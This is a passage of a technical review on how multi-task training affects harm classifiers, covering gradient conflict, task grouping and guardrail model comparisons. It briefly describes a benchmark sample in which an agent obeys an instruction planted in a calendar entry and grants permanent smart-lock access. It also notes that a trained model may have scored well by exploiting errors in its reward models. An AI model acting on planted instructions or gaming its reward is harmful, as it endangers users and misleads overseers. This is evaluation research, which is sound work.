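Kurin and colleagues tested whether such gains would hold against a stronger baseline. They compared the unweighted sum of losses with PCGrad, MGDA and several other specialised methods on three image benchmarks and the same robot tasks. Every method could use standard techniques to reduce overfitting, including dropout, a penalty on large weights, and early stopping. They chose each image model on validation data and reported its results on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results.

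No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with 40 yes/no attributes, the confidence intervals overlapped widely, even for a method that draws the task weights at random at every step. On the robot tasks, the plain sum matched PCGrad once the training setup normalised the rewards and stored more past experience. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through CelebA, though only 30% longer on a two-task dataset of street scenes. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

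Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. When they removed dropout and the weight penalty on CelebA, the specialised methods overfitted later than the plain sum, but the plain sum did just as well if training stopped earlier. Without this regularisation, the plain sum also drove every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict had not prevented the network from fitting the tasks. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly masks gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. Masking entries regardless of sign gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the randomness mattered more than resolving the conflict. Kurin and colleagues call this only a partial explanation and do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

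Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared multi-task optimization methods with a range of weighted sums. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once, keeping the models small to increase interference. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares of French examples, from 10% to 90%, and six learning rates. The best of these models formed a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages.

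When French was paired with Chinese or German, PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods only matched trade-offs that weighted sums had already achieved. The task weights implied by their updates barely changed during most runs, so the methods behaved like fixed weights. When French was paired with Romanian, which had only 610,320 examples to French's 41 million, a weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 did best on both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on held-out text. A harm predictor with one rare and one common harm resembles the French and Romanian pair more than the other two.

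Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found gains that later disappeared. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting that grid changed measured performance six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore doesn't show that a small gain is real. Published CelebA error rates for MGDA alone range from 8.25% to 10.82%. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the average error was 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA.

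The two papers differ on whether task weights need tuning. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on the street-scene dataset, although one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models on the same dataset gave the larger loss less than 20% of the weight. Model selection may explain part of the difference. Kurin and colleagues picked the best version of the network separately for each performance measure, which can hide a trade-off that a developer would face when choosing a single version.

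Tuning the weights takes much more computation as tasks are added. Trying nine values for each of the nine relative weights among ten harms would mean testing about 387 million combinations. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid search takes too much computation to serve as a general method. They show that good fixed weights exist for two tasks, but a developer whose model has ten heads still has to find weights for all ten. A method that reached a reasonable compromise without tuning would be useful even if it never went beyond the trade-off curve.

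### Conflict as a predictor of transfer

Gradient conflict could cause negative transfer even if a specialised method fails to help, because the method might be a poor remedy. Two later studies therefore examined the link between conflict and transfer directly.

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify either paintings or quick sketches, using images in all the other styles as extra training data. Starting from the same half-trained network each time, they took one joint training step with a different weight on the extra data. They then compared the angle between the gradients for the target task and the extra data with the change in performance on held-out images. The two were not strongly related, and some of the worst negative transfer occurred when the gradients agreed closely.

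Replacing the extra data with a penalty on large weights produced a similar pattern. The penalty's gradient can oppose the target task's gradient and slow the fit to the training data, yet still improve performance on new data. A conflicting task may act the same way.

Jiang and colleagues point instead to the mix of training data. A small weight on the other styles improved performance on paintings and a large weight reduced it, while every weight reduced performance on sketches. A measure based on the network's confidence on test images suggested that, as its weight increased, the extra data first moved the training mix closer to the painting test images and then further away, but moved it steadily away from the sketches. This resembles the earlier finding that two tasks with similar true weights can interfere when their data vary along different directions. The experiment covers one dataset,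 and a single training step may have a different effect from a full run.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, followed complete training runs on image benchmarks and on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. To test whether conflict hurts performance by stopping training too early, at a higher training loss, they compared joint and single-task networks at equal training loss. Differences in held-out performance, some favoring joint training and some not, appeared within a few epochs, in some cases when the loss was still a million times its final value. Joint training usually ended at a higher training loss, but that could not explain differences that had appeared so early.

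One of their experiments split a set of clothing images in half and trained a classifier on both halves together. Adding the second half improved performance when its labels were correct, but pushed it below the single-task level when they were randomly shuffled. In Caruana's experiment, shuffling the labels of the extra tasks had only lowered performance to about the single-task level. Yet both joint runs scored better than the single-task run on several measures that researchers use to explain why networks generalise, such as how sharply the loss rises around the current parameters.

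Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of gradient conflict by changing which tasks trained together. More conflict was associated with worse progress on the training loss but had little or no correlation with performance on new data. This weakens the case for using the angle between gradients to measure task affinity. Conflict can still matter, because a backbone that cannot fit its training labels will not predict harm well. But frequent conflicts during training are not enough to show that a harm predictor would do better if trained alone.

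### Arguments for handling conflict

Some researchers still treat conflict as a main cause of negative transfer. Jeong and Yoon (2025) argue in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* that the results of Jiang and colleagues concern auxiliary tasks, where only the target task counts, and that conflict remains a key factor when a network has to do well on every task. But both Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues scored every task and found no consistent benefit from removing conflict.

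Jeong and Yoon, like Jiang and colleagues, found that transformers overfit under an earlier method that gives each task its own copy of the layers where gradients conflict most. Their own method keeps the layers shared and adds small task-specific transformations, or extra task-specific inputs, where gradients conflict. They report consistent gains on vision tasks, but the method also adds parameters for each task, so the gains can't be attributed to removing conflict alone.

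In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model, and give each objective, such as helpfulness or safety, its own loss. They argue that a fixed weighted sum of these losses can miss an update that would improve all the objectives. In the example with g₂ = (−2, 1), only weight ratios between 2 to 1 and 2.5 to 1 improve both tasks. That range moves during training, so fixed weights may not stay inside it.

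Chen and colleagues modify CAGrad because they found that its correction can shift the update too far towards an objective to which the developer gave little weight. They cap each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight. For example, if helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and the correction mixes their gradients at 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers safety's share to 0.2 and leaves helpfulness's at 0.3. They report better trade-offs than earlier reward-free methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

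Their convergence theorem is weaker than the argument for the method. It shows that every limit point of the training process is a stationary point of the weighted sum, where ordinary training on that sum could also come to rest. Any advantage must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point or reaching one sooner. The theorem's bound on how long it takes to reach one is also tightest when the correction is switched off. The evidence for the method is thus experimental, and the best test would be to compare it with a baseline whose weights had been tuned as thoroughly as those of Xin and colleagues.

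### Measurements from language model training

Two studies from 2026 measured gradient conflict while training large language models with reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and general chat in the same batches. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used a reward model to score chat responses. The gradients from the two tasks often conflicted, but the degree of conflict varied between training steps and between parts of the network.

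An angle for the whole network can hide this variation. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the inner products within each module, such as an attention block or a feed-forward block. If one module contributes +3 and another −1, the total is +2, and ordinary PCGrad does nothing about the second module. If they contribute +1 and −2, the total is −1, and PCGrad also alters the module where the tasks agree. Modular Gradient Surgery applies the PCGrad rule within each module separately. The average scores over all the test benchmarks were:

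| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | PCGrad on the whole network | PCGrad by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, with instruction following added | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen, with instruction following added | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

Both kinds of projection gave clear gains with two domains, but projecting by module added little over projecting on the whole network. With three domains, projection by module helped Llama a good deal but raised Qwen's score by only 0.4 points, and Qwen scored lower with whole-network projection than with plain mixing. One chat benchmark, on which Qwen's score rose from 26.2 to 59.3, accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.5 points that Qwen gained on average with two domains.

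The type of module mattered too. Leaving the layer-normalisation parameters out of the projection sharply reduced performance in both mathematics and chat, although these parameters make up the smallest share of the network. The projections took about 163 seconds in a run of some 30 hours, so Kurin and colleagues' objection about computational overhead is much weaker here. Their objection about baselines still applies, because Cai and colleagues used an even mixture of mathematics and chat in their main comparison, though they also tried other proportions with plain mixing and found that none matched the specialist models.

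In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied usefulness and harmlessness, the two objectives of Safe RLHF. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, using one model to score each response's usefulness and another to score its harmlessness. Their method, ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient), applies PCGrad's projection when the two gradients conflict. When the gradients agree, it makes their contributions more equal. For example, if one gradient is four times as large as the other, ORPG moves the update part of the way towards a mixture in which the larger gradient counts only twice as much, and keeps the length of the original sum.

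The gradients agreed through most of training. The table gives the average cosine between them and the share of updates in which they conflicted:

| Training steps | ORPG: cosine | ORPG: conflicts | PCGrad: cosine | PCGrad: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 0.66 | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| 34–66 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |
| 67–100 | 0.27 | 19.1% | 0.52 | 0% |

Over the whole run, ORPG projected the gradients in 6.5% of updates. PCGrad never found a conflict, so it did exactly what the plain sum does. The results on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs, were:

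| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |

The small gap between PCGrad and the plain sum can only be noise, and it is well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of ORPG's advantage comes from balancing gradients that already agree. In this experiment, conflicts appeared only in the two versions with this balancing, which also scored highest.

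Fang and colleagues gave both rewards equal weight throughout, so a different fixed weighting might have achieved some of the same gain. The usefulness and harmlessness models that supplied the training signal also scored the final responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from responses that exploit errors in those models.

Both studies measured gradients in the language model that writes the responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about cost models. In reinforcement learning, the gradients depend on which responses the model produces and their relative scores, whereas a cost model's gradients depend on annotators' labels for a fixed set of texts. Even if usefulness and harmlessness agree while a language model learns to write better responses, the heads for threats and privacy violations can conflict in a shared backbone. Researchers have also found conflict within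 reward models, which are closer to harm predictors. A direct test would record the angles between the heads' gradients and the gradients' sizes in each module while the backbone trains, then compare these measurements with the transfer to each harm.

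## Choosing which predictors should share a model

A developer with fifteen harm predictors can train them all on one shared backbone, train fifteen separate models, or divide the predictors among a few backbones so that each one trains with the harms that help it and apart from those that hurt it. Researchers call this last option task grouping. Grouping is hard because the developer can't tell in advance which harms help each other, and testing every combination takes too much computation.

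### The size of the problem

Fifteen harm categories form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Each category can be in a group or out of it, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible groups. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, state the problem as

maximise Σₜ max gain(G → t), choosing at most B groups

Here gain(G → t) is the relative fall in held-out loss on task t when t is trained in group G instead of alone. The maximum runs over the chosen groups that contain t, and B is the developer's limit on the number of backbones. The problem is NP-hard, but search algorithms that discard unpromising combinations early can handle a small number of tasks. With fifteen harms, training the 32,767 models needed to measure the gains takes more compute than the search.

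The formula allows a harm to belong to more than one group. For example, harassment labels could help train the backbone that predicts threats, while the harassment score comes from another backbone. This takes extra training but no extra computation when the predictors are in use.

### Measuring pairs of tasks

The most direct approach is to train the tasks in pairs and measure the gains. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Standley, Zamir and colleagues did this in 2020 with tasks from Taskonomy, a large computer vision benchmark. Joint training often lowered overall performance, and one task could gain from another without helping it in return. The gains also changed with the amount of data and the size of the network, so tasks can help each other in one setting and hurt each other in another.

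The pooling example above suggests that the more labels a harm has, the more similar another harm must be for its labels to help. A grouping that suits a pilot study with 1,000 labels per harm may therefore be wrong for a final dataset with 50,000.

Standley and colleagues estimated the gains from training larger groups of tasks together from the results for pairs, then used these estimates to assign tasks to a few networks. These networks could be more accurate than either one large shared network or many single-task networks, and take less computation to run. For fifteen harms, however, this approach means training a network on each of 105 pairs, perhaps several times.

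Similarity measures that take less compute have been a poor substitute for measuring the gain from joint training directly. Azorin and colleagues compared six such scores with the measured gain for every pair of tasks on Taskonomy. One score was the distance between two tasks in a taxonomy. Two others compared single-task models, one by the features they had learned and the other by the parts of the input that most affected their predictions. A fourth gave the model one task's correct label as an extra input and measured how much this helped with the other task. The last two used gradients from joint training. The scores did not correlate well with the actual gains, though some were more informative than others.

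### Task affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate all the pairwise effects during a single training run that includes every task. At each training step they compute the loss on task j, update the shared parameters using only task i's gradient, and compute the loss on task j again on the same batch. They then discard the trial update and continue with normal training. The affinity of task i for task j at step t is

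Zᵗ(i → j) = 1 − Lⱼ(after the step on i) / Lⱼ(before it)

A value of 0.10 means the step on task i lowered task j's loss by 10%, and a negative value means the step raised the loss. The final affinity is the average of Zᵗ over the training run.

Suppose that the losses on one batch are 0.50 for threats, 0.40 for harassment and 0.80 for privacy violations. The table shows the losses after a trial step on each harm, with the affinity in brackets:

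| Step on | Threats | Harassment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | – | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.80 (0) |
| Harassment | 0.51 (−0.02) | – | 0.76 (0.05) |
| Privacy | 0.49 (0.02) | 0.42 (−0.05) | – |

Training on threats helps the harassment predictor, but training on harassment slightly hurts the threat predictor. For a larger group, Fifty and colleagues average the other members' affinities toward each task. With all three harms in one group, the averages are 0 for threats and 0.025 for each of the other two.

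If the developer treats these numbers as predicted gains and can run two backbones, the highest total gain comes from training one on threats and harassment and the other on harassment and privacy. The first backbone provides the harassment score, with a gain of 0.10, and the second provides the privacy score, with a gain of 0.05. The threat predictor loses 0.02, so the total is 0.13. Maximising the total can therefore make one predictor worse. A developer who considers threats the most serious of the three harms would have to give the threat predictor more weight or rule out any group that makes it worse.

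For a very small step of plain gradient descent, the affinity is approximately

Zᵗ(i → j) ≈ η(gᵢ · gⱼ) / Lⱼ

where η is the step size and gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients. The inner product is the same in both directions, so at that step the two affinities have the same sign. Opposite signs, as in the table, appear only when the step is large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter. That makes affinity partly a property of the training settings. Fifty and colleagues found that the groupings changed with the batch size and the learning rate, and they warn against reading affinity as a measure of how similar two tasks are.

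They also show, using quadratic losses, that the partner with the higher affinity is not always the better one. For example, suppose task j's loss is (θ − 1)², θ starts at 0, and a step on task j alone moves θ to 0.8. A partner whose step also moves θ by 0.8 has an affinity of 0.96, while one whose step moves θ by 0.2 has an affinity of 0.36. But when each partner's step is added to task j's own, the first takes θ to 1.6, where the loss is 0.36, and the second takes θ to 1, where the loss is zero.

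### How well affinity predicts the gains

Ayman and colleagues tested affinity against measured gains on four datasets. They also proposed a cheaper score, which replaces the trial steps with inner products of gradients that training computes anyway, adjusted for momentum. The correlations with the true gains of pairs were:

| Dataset | Tasks | Fifty and colleagues | Ayman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
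| Face attributes (CelebA) | 9 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Temperature series | 7 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Properties of molecules | 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Public transport demand | 10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the gains. This fits the earlier finding that conflict between gradients only weakly predicts performance on new data.

Averaging pairwise estimates adds another error for larger groups. If threats and harassment each help a hate speech predictor by teaching it to recognise insults, adding both may help little more than adding one. The average does not account for this overlap. Ayman and colleagues therefore train a small number of groups in full and use the measured gains to correct the estimates. One correction fits a curve that predicts gain from affinity, and a second adjusts for which tasks are in the group. With ten fully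 trained groups, the correlation between predicted and true gains for other groups ranged from 0.45 on CelebA to 0.84 on the temperature data.

Better predictions did not always produce better groupings. With two groups on CelebA, the method's total loss was 49.92, compared with 49.67 for the affinities of Fifty and colleagues and 49.27 for the best possible grouping. With four groups, the method had a lower loss than the affinities, 49.41 compared with 49.94, and the best possible was 48.38. With four groups on the transport data, the loss was 17.59 for the method and 18.25 for the affinities, while the best grouping that Ayman and colleagues found had a loss of 16.79.

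They also report losses up to 7.4% lower than with PCGrad. Their method's figures are for four groups, each with its own network. PCGrad only changes the updates within a single network, so some of the advantage may come from the extra parameters.

*DMTG* (2024) objects that all such methods choose the groups, often based only on pairs of tasks, before training them. Its method learns the grouping and the tasks together in one run.

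### Harms with separate datasets

Fifty and colleagues compute both losses on the same batch, so the texts in the batch need labels for both harms. Many harm datasets don't have both. One team may label social media posts for harassment while another labels chatbot conversations for privacy violations.

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradients reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share enough training examples. They define the overlap between two tasks as the number of examples with labels for both, divided by the number with a label for at least one. Starting with molecules that had every label, they removed shared examples in stages. At each stage, they compared the cosine between two tasks' gradients with the correlation between the tasks' labels. Across task pairs,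 the two measures correlated at 0.79 with full overlap, 0.70 with 50%, 0.53 with 40%, 0.25 with 30% and 0.15 with 10%.

Zhang and Cheng recommend an overlap of at least 40%. For two separate harm datasets of 10,000 texts each, that would mean adding the missing label to 8,000 of the 20,000 texts. They tested only molecules, so the exact threshold may not carry over to language.

The concern behind the threshold does apply to harm predictors. Social media posts and chatbot conversations differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and these differences also affect the gradients. If the harassment and privacy gradients conflict, the cause may be the two kinds of text rather than the two harms. A developer who then trained a separate model for each harm might miss a benefit of sharing that would have appeared with more varied data for each harm.

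The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker. Zhang and Cheng compute the label correlations from the shared molecules, so their standard of comparison also becomes unreliable when fewer molecules are shared. They attribute about half of the decline to this. They also present a proof that gradients on samples with no overlap carry no information about how tasks are related, but this cannot hold in general. If a developer randomly splits a harassment dataset in half and treats the halves as two tasks, no text belongs to both, yet the gradients will point in similar directions because both estimate the same average and only their sampling noise is independent.

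Affinity can be unreliable even when the labels overlap completely. In CelebA, every photograph has labels for all the attributes, yet the correlations between affinity and gain were only 0.16 and 0.32. But Zhang and Cheng found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and gain for 66 pairs of toxicity tests.

Zhang and Cheng then clustered molecular tasks by gradient similarity and trained one network per cluster. With three clusters, the average ranking quality (AUC) was 76.1%, compared with 73.4% for random groups. This is a difference of 2.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 3.7%, which matches the gain they quote. The clusters did better than nine of ten random groupings. They report no comparison with a single shared network, so the experiment does not show whether the tasks needed separating.

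Developers want to predict transfer, which also depends on differences between datasets. If the harassment and privacy predictors will train on different kinds of text, gradients measured on those texts reflect that difference, which matters in practice. Measuring affinity on both a common sample and the actual training data would help separate the effect of the harms from that of the texts.

### Training compatible groups in turn

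Another option is to keep one backbone and change which tasks train at the same time. Patapati and Noronha (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a scheduler called SON-GOKU that works as follows:

1. Keep a moving average of each task's gradient on the shared parameters.
2. Compute the cosine between every two averages, and mark the tasks as conflicting if it is below −τ, where τ is a chosen threshold.
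3. Draw a graph with a point for each task and a line between each conflicting pair.
4. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
5. Train the tasks of one colour at each step, moving through the colours in turn.
6. Redraw and recolour the graph at regular intervals.

Finding the smallest number of colours can be hard, so the scheduler uses a simple rule that starts with the tasks that have the most conflicts. For example, if threats conflict with privacy and fraud, and harassment conflicts with privacy, then threats and harassment get the first colour, privacy and fraud get the second, and the two groups train on alternate steps. If no task conflicts with more than Δ others, the rule needs at most Δ + 1 colours, and every task trains at least once every Δ + 1 steps.

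All the tasks still update the same parameters, so a step for one group can undo progress made by another. Patapati and Noronha derive a larger guaranteed fall in the loss for separate steps than for one combined step, using the same gradients and step size. With plain gradient descent, however, applying the same gradients one after another moves the parameters to the same point as applying their sum. Any real advantage must come from computing new gradients between steps or from how the optimiser handles separate steps.

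The experiments were more favourable. On CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, joint training with equal weights reached 55% accuracy and the SON-GOKU scheduler reached 65%. FAMO, a method that adapts the task weights during training, reached 64%, but its difference from SON-GOKU was within the variation between runs. Patapati and Noronha had added tasks chosen to help or hurt the main ones, so these tests may have contained more interference than a typical set of tasks. They also did not compare SON-GOKU with a weighted sum that used tuned, fixed weights. In the previous section, comparison with that baseline removed most of the apparent gains.

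Colouring the graph once and keeping those groups lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61%, which is further evidence that affinity changes during training. Estimating conflicts from only the latest batch did worse on every dataset. The method is also much faster than PCGrad when there are many tasks. In a timing test with 16 tasks, it took about 6 seconds, compared with 177 for PCGrad and 0.4 for plain training.

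The scheduler computes each task's gradient on an independent batch, so when harm predictors have separate datasets, it may put harms in different groups because their texts differ. This is the problem Zhang and Cheng describe. It does less damage here than a permanent split would, because the harms still share a backbone and the scheduler keeps revising the groups.

### What a study of harm categories would need

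A grouping study for harm predictors should start with texts that have labels for every harm, like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. It would then need to measure how well each predictor performs alone and how much a set of groups truly gains, and use a separate set of groups to check the predicted gains. Training 15 predictors alone and in all 105 pairs, with three random seeds each, takes 360 runs. The approach of Ayman and colleagues would take 78, because each seed needs one affinity run, ten group runs and the 15 single-predictor runs.

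The gains are hard to measure for rare harms. In the SafeAtlas-VL data of Wang and colleagues, radicalisation accounts for 3,103 of 528,916 judgments of requests, or 0.59%. A test set with a tenth of the data would contain about 310 such cases. If a predictor catches 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 2.3 percentage points, as large as many of the gains that grouping might produce. Testing the predictors being compared on the same texts reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but a study of fifteen harms would still need to collect extra examples of the rare ones.

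The study should measure gains in calibration as well as ranking. The comparison should include one backbone for all the harms, random groupings with the same number of backbones, and groupings by meaning. Each should have the backbone size and amount of data that the developer plans to use.

The obvious way to group predictors is by meaning, because every harm taxonomy already groups harms that way. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) goes further than sharing a model and merges 12 standard hazards into seven categories, so that each category has enough training data. Each merged category has a single score, so the model no longer distinguishes the hazards within it, whereas sharing a backbone would have kept a separate score for each hazard.

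A taxonomy groups harms by their consequences or by the rules they break, and these groups may not match the text features a predictor depends on. A threat, a description of a massacre and instructions for building a bomb are all violent. Recognising the threat depends on who is speaking to whom, while recognising the instructions depends on technical detail. The bomb instructions may share more useful features with instructions for making drugs or writing malware than with the threat.

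Zhang and Cheng's molecular experiments show a similar mismatch. They clustered 12 toxicity tests by gradient similarity and compared the clusters with biologists' classifications, using an index on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Agreement was 0.65 for nine detailed pathways but only 0.18 for the two broad families of tests. Dividing 12 tests into nine clusters leaves few pairs in the same cluster, so the 0.65 rests on little evidence. The 0.18 is more relevant to a developer who plans to group harms broadly, with all violent harms on one backbone and all privacy harms on another.

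## Evidence from harm classifiers

Most of the experiments described so far used images, molecules or general language tasks. Researchers have also studied harm classifiers, but few have trained the same predictors both jointly and separately.

### OpenAI's moderation model

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe the model behind OpenAI's moderation service. It scores a text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for the most severe forms of the first three. The eight categories share a pretrained GPT backbone, and each has its own head, a small network with a hidden layer of 256 units. Markov and colleagues say that separate heads cause less interference between categories and have fewer parameters to train than a single deep output network with eight outputs.

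They give no figures for this claim. Both designs share the backbone, so the comparison concerns only the layers above it. They also report no comparison with eight separate models.

Another of their experiments shows that new training data can improve some heads of a shared model while making others worse. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples to about 90,000 public texts. Some of the examples paired insults with either an identity group or an object, to stop the model from treating the names of groups as hateful. On a precision–recall measure that suits rare categories, the score for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 and the score for sexual content involving minors from 0.592 to 0.779, but the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The fall could be due to interference, but it could also be noise, because graphic violence makes up only 0.25% of randomly sampled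 texts.

### One model against five experts

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that different harms need different decision boundaries and that a single model trained on all of them blurs these boundaries. They built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work from nine earlier datasets. About half are unsafe. Three commercial language models relabelled every sample using a common list of 15 categories, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed.

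Thirty-five percent of the unsafe samples belong to more than one category. In one, an agent reads a calendar entry with a planted instruction and gives someone permanent access to a smart lock. The sample counts as an agent safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent misconduct.

RouteGuard, Mo and colleagues' system, divides the categories among five experts, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. Each expert is a separately fine-tuned copy of Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. It outputs the categories in its domain that a text violates, or "none" if there are none. A router, another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, first selects which experts, if any, process each text. The system then combines the selected experts' categories into one list. Since the models output category names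 instead of numerical scores, the experiment does not measure calibration.

Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single models fine-tuned on all 15 categories. They trained on seven of the nine sources and kept the other two to test on unfamiliar data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's cases that a model detects with the share of its flags that are correct. Macro F1 averages the 15 category scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones, while micro F1 pools all the decisions. RouteGuard's parameter counts include the router and all five experts.

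| System | Parameters, billions | Familiar sources, macro | Familiar sources, micro | New sources, macro | New sources, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 62.65 | 69.83 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 69.37 | 71.20 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 69.93 | 71.27 | 20.55 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 70.54 | 71.84 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 68.80 | 70.35 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 3.6 | 67.76 | 70.58 | – | – |
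| RouteGuard, 4B router | 7 | 70.24 | 71.88 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 11 | 70.99 | 72.21 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, the best RouteGuard system beats the best single model by only 0.37 points in micro F1. Mo and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so the gap may be noise. The smallest version beats a single 0.6B model by about 5 points in macro F1, but it has six times as many parameters in total, and the single 2B ShieldGemma model beats it on both micro and macro F1. RouteGuard with a 4B router performs about as well as the single 8B Qwen3Guard. At a fixed total number of parameters, dividing the harms among experts therefore brought no clear gain on familiar sources.

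On the new sources, RouteGuard leads the best single model by 6.7 points in micro F1. The choice of pretrained model matters much more here. Llama Guard 3 and the 8B Qwen3Guard were close on familiar sources but differ by 23.3 points on the new ones. RouteGuard's advantage is more in naming the harm category than in detecting harm. With a 4B router, it has an F1 of 66.05 at telling unsafe texts from safe ones, compared with 66.11 for Llama Guard 3. Both category measures use only texts that annotators labelled unsafe, so they don't count false alarms on safe texts.

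Mo and colleagues also compared each expert with a single model of the same size on the expert's own domain:

| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
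| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

The experts' advantage in physical harm shrinks from 5.5 points at 0.6B to 2.0 at 8B, as one would expect if the small single model lacked capacity. In social risks, the single model overtakes the expert as size increases, possibly because of positive transfer. In agent safety, however, the expert still leads by 10.5 points at 8B.

These domain scores seem to be calculated differently from the overall scores. The appendix assigns 14 of the 15 categories to an expert, leaving out the terrorism and organised crime category. Even if the single 0.6B model scored zero on that category, its domain scores would imply an average of 69.8 over all 15, but its overall macro F1 is 62.65. Mo and colleagues may have tested each domain only on texts that belong to it. An expert would then have no chance to wrongly flag texts from other domains, so the comparison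 could favour the experts.

### Other explanations for the experts' lead

A good part of RouteGuard's performance comes from its router. When Mo and colleagues sent texts to the same experts using four simpler routers, micro F1 fell to between 55.41 and 66.74 on familiar sources, below every fine-tuned single model, and to between 19.34 and 38.78 on the new sources. The router is a single model trained on texts from all the domains, so RouteGuard still depends on shared layers to choose an expert, which is its first and perhaps hardest step.

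Mo and colleagues tested whether specialised experts help by replacing those in RouteGuard with five 0.6B models that each covered all 15 categories and differed only in their random seed. This control had the same number of parameters as RouteGuard, and its router learned to pick the models most likely to be right. When a 0.6B router picked two of these models, macro F1 was slightly higher than RouteGuard's. If interference were a serious problem for models of this size, the specialised experts should have scored higher.

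With a 4B router, RouteGuard outperformed the control, because the control gained little from the larger router. Mo and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, but the two routers perform different tasks. RouteGuard's router recognises the domain of a text, which is part of naming the category, and a larger model can do that better. The control's router predicts which of five nearly identical models will be right on a given text, and there may be little for a larger model to learn. The result shows that a strong router works well with specialised experts, but not that sharing a backbone harms the predictors.

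The experts also have an easier output task. The agent expert chooses between one category and "none", while a single model has to identify all the correct categories out of 15. To separate this advantage from interference, a developer could train one model on all five experts' tasks, with an instruction that names the domain. This model would choose from the same short list of answers as each expert but would share its parameters across domains. If it matched the experts, the shorter list would explain their lead.

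The large gap in agent safety may also be due to the format and small size of the agent data. Records of an agent's tool calls look very different from chat messages, and the three agent sources supply only 2,564 of the 32,460 samples. As in Kang's alloy experiment, training with much larger datasets may reduce performance on a small one, whether or not the tasks conflict.

Mo and colleagues also added the five domains one after another. Single models fine-tuned on each new domain got worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard retained more of this ability. This tests forgetting, which can happen even when training on all the domains at once would cause no interference. RouteGuard also had an advantage because its router trained on a 20% sample of the data from all the domains added so far.

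### Evidence of positive transfer

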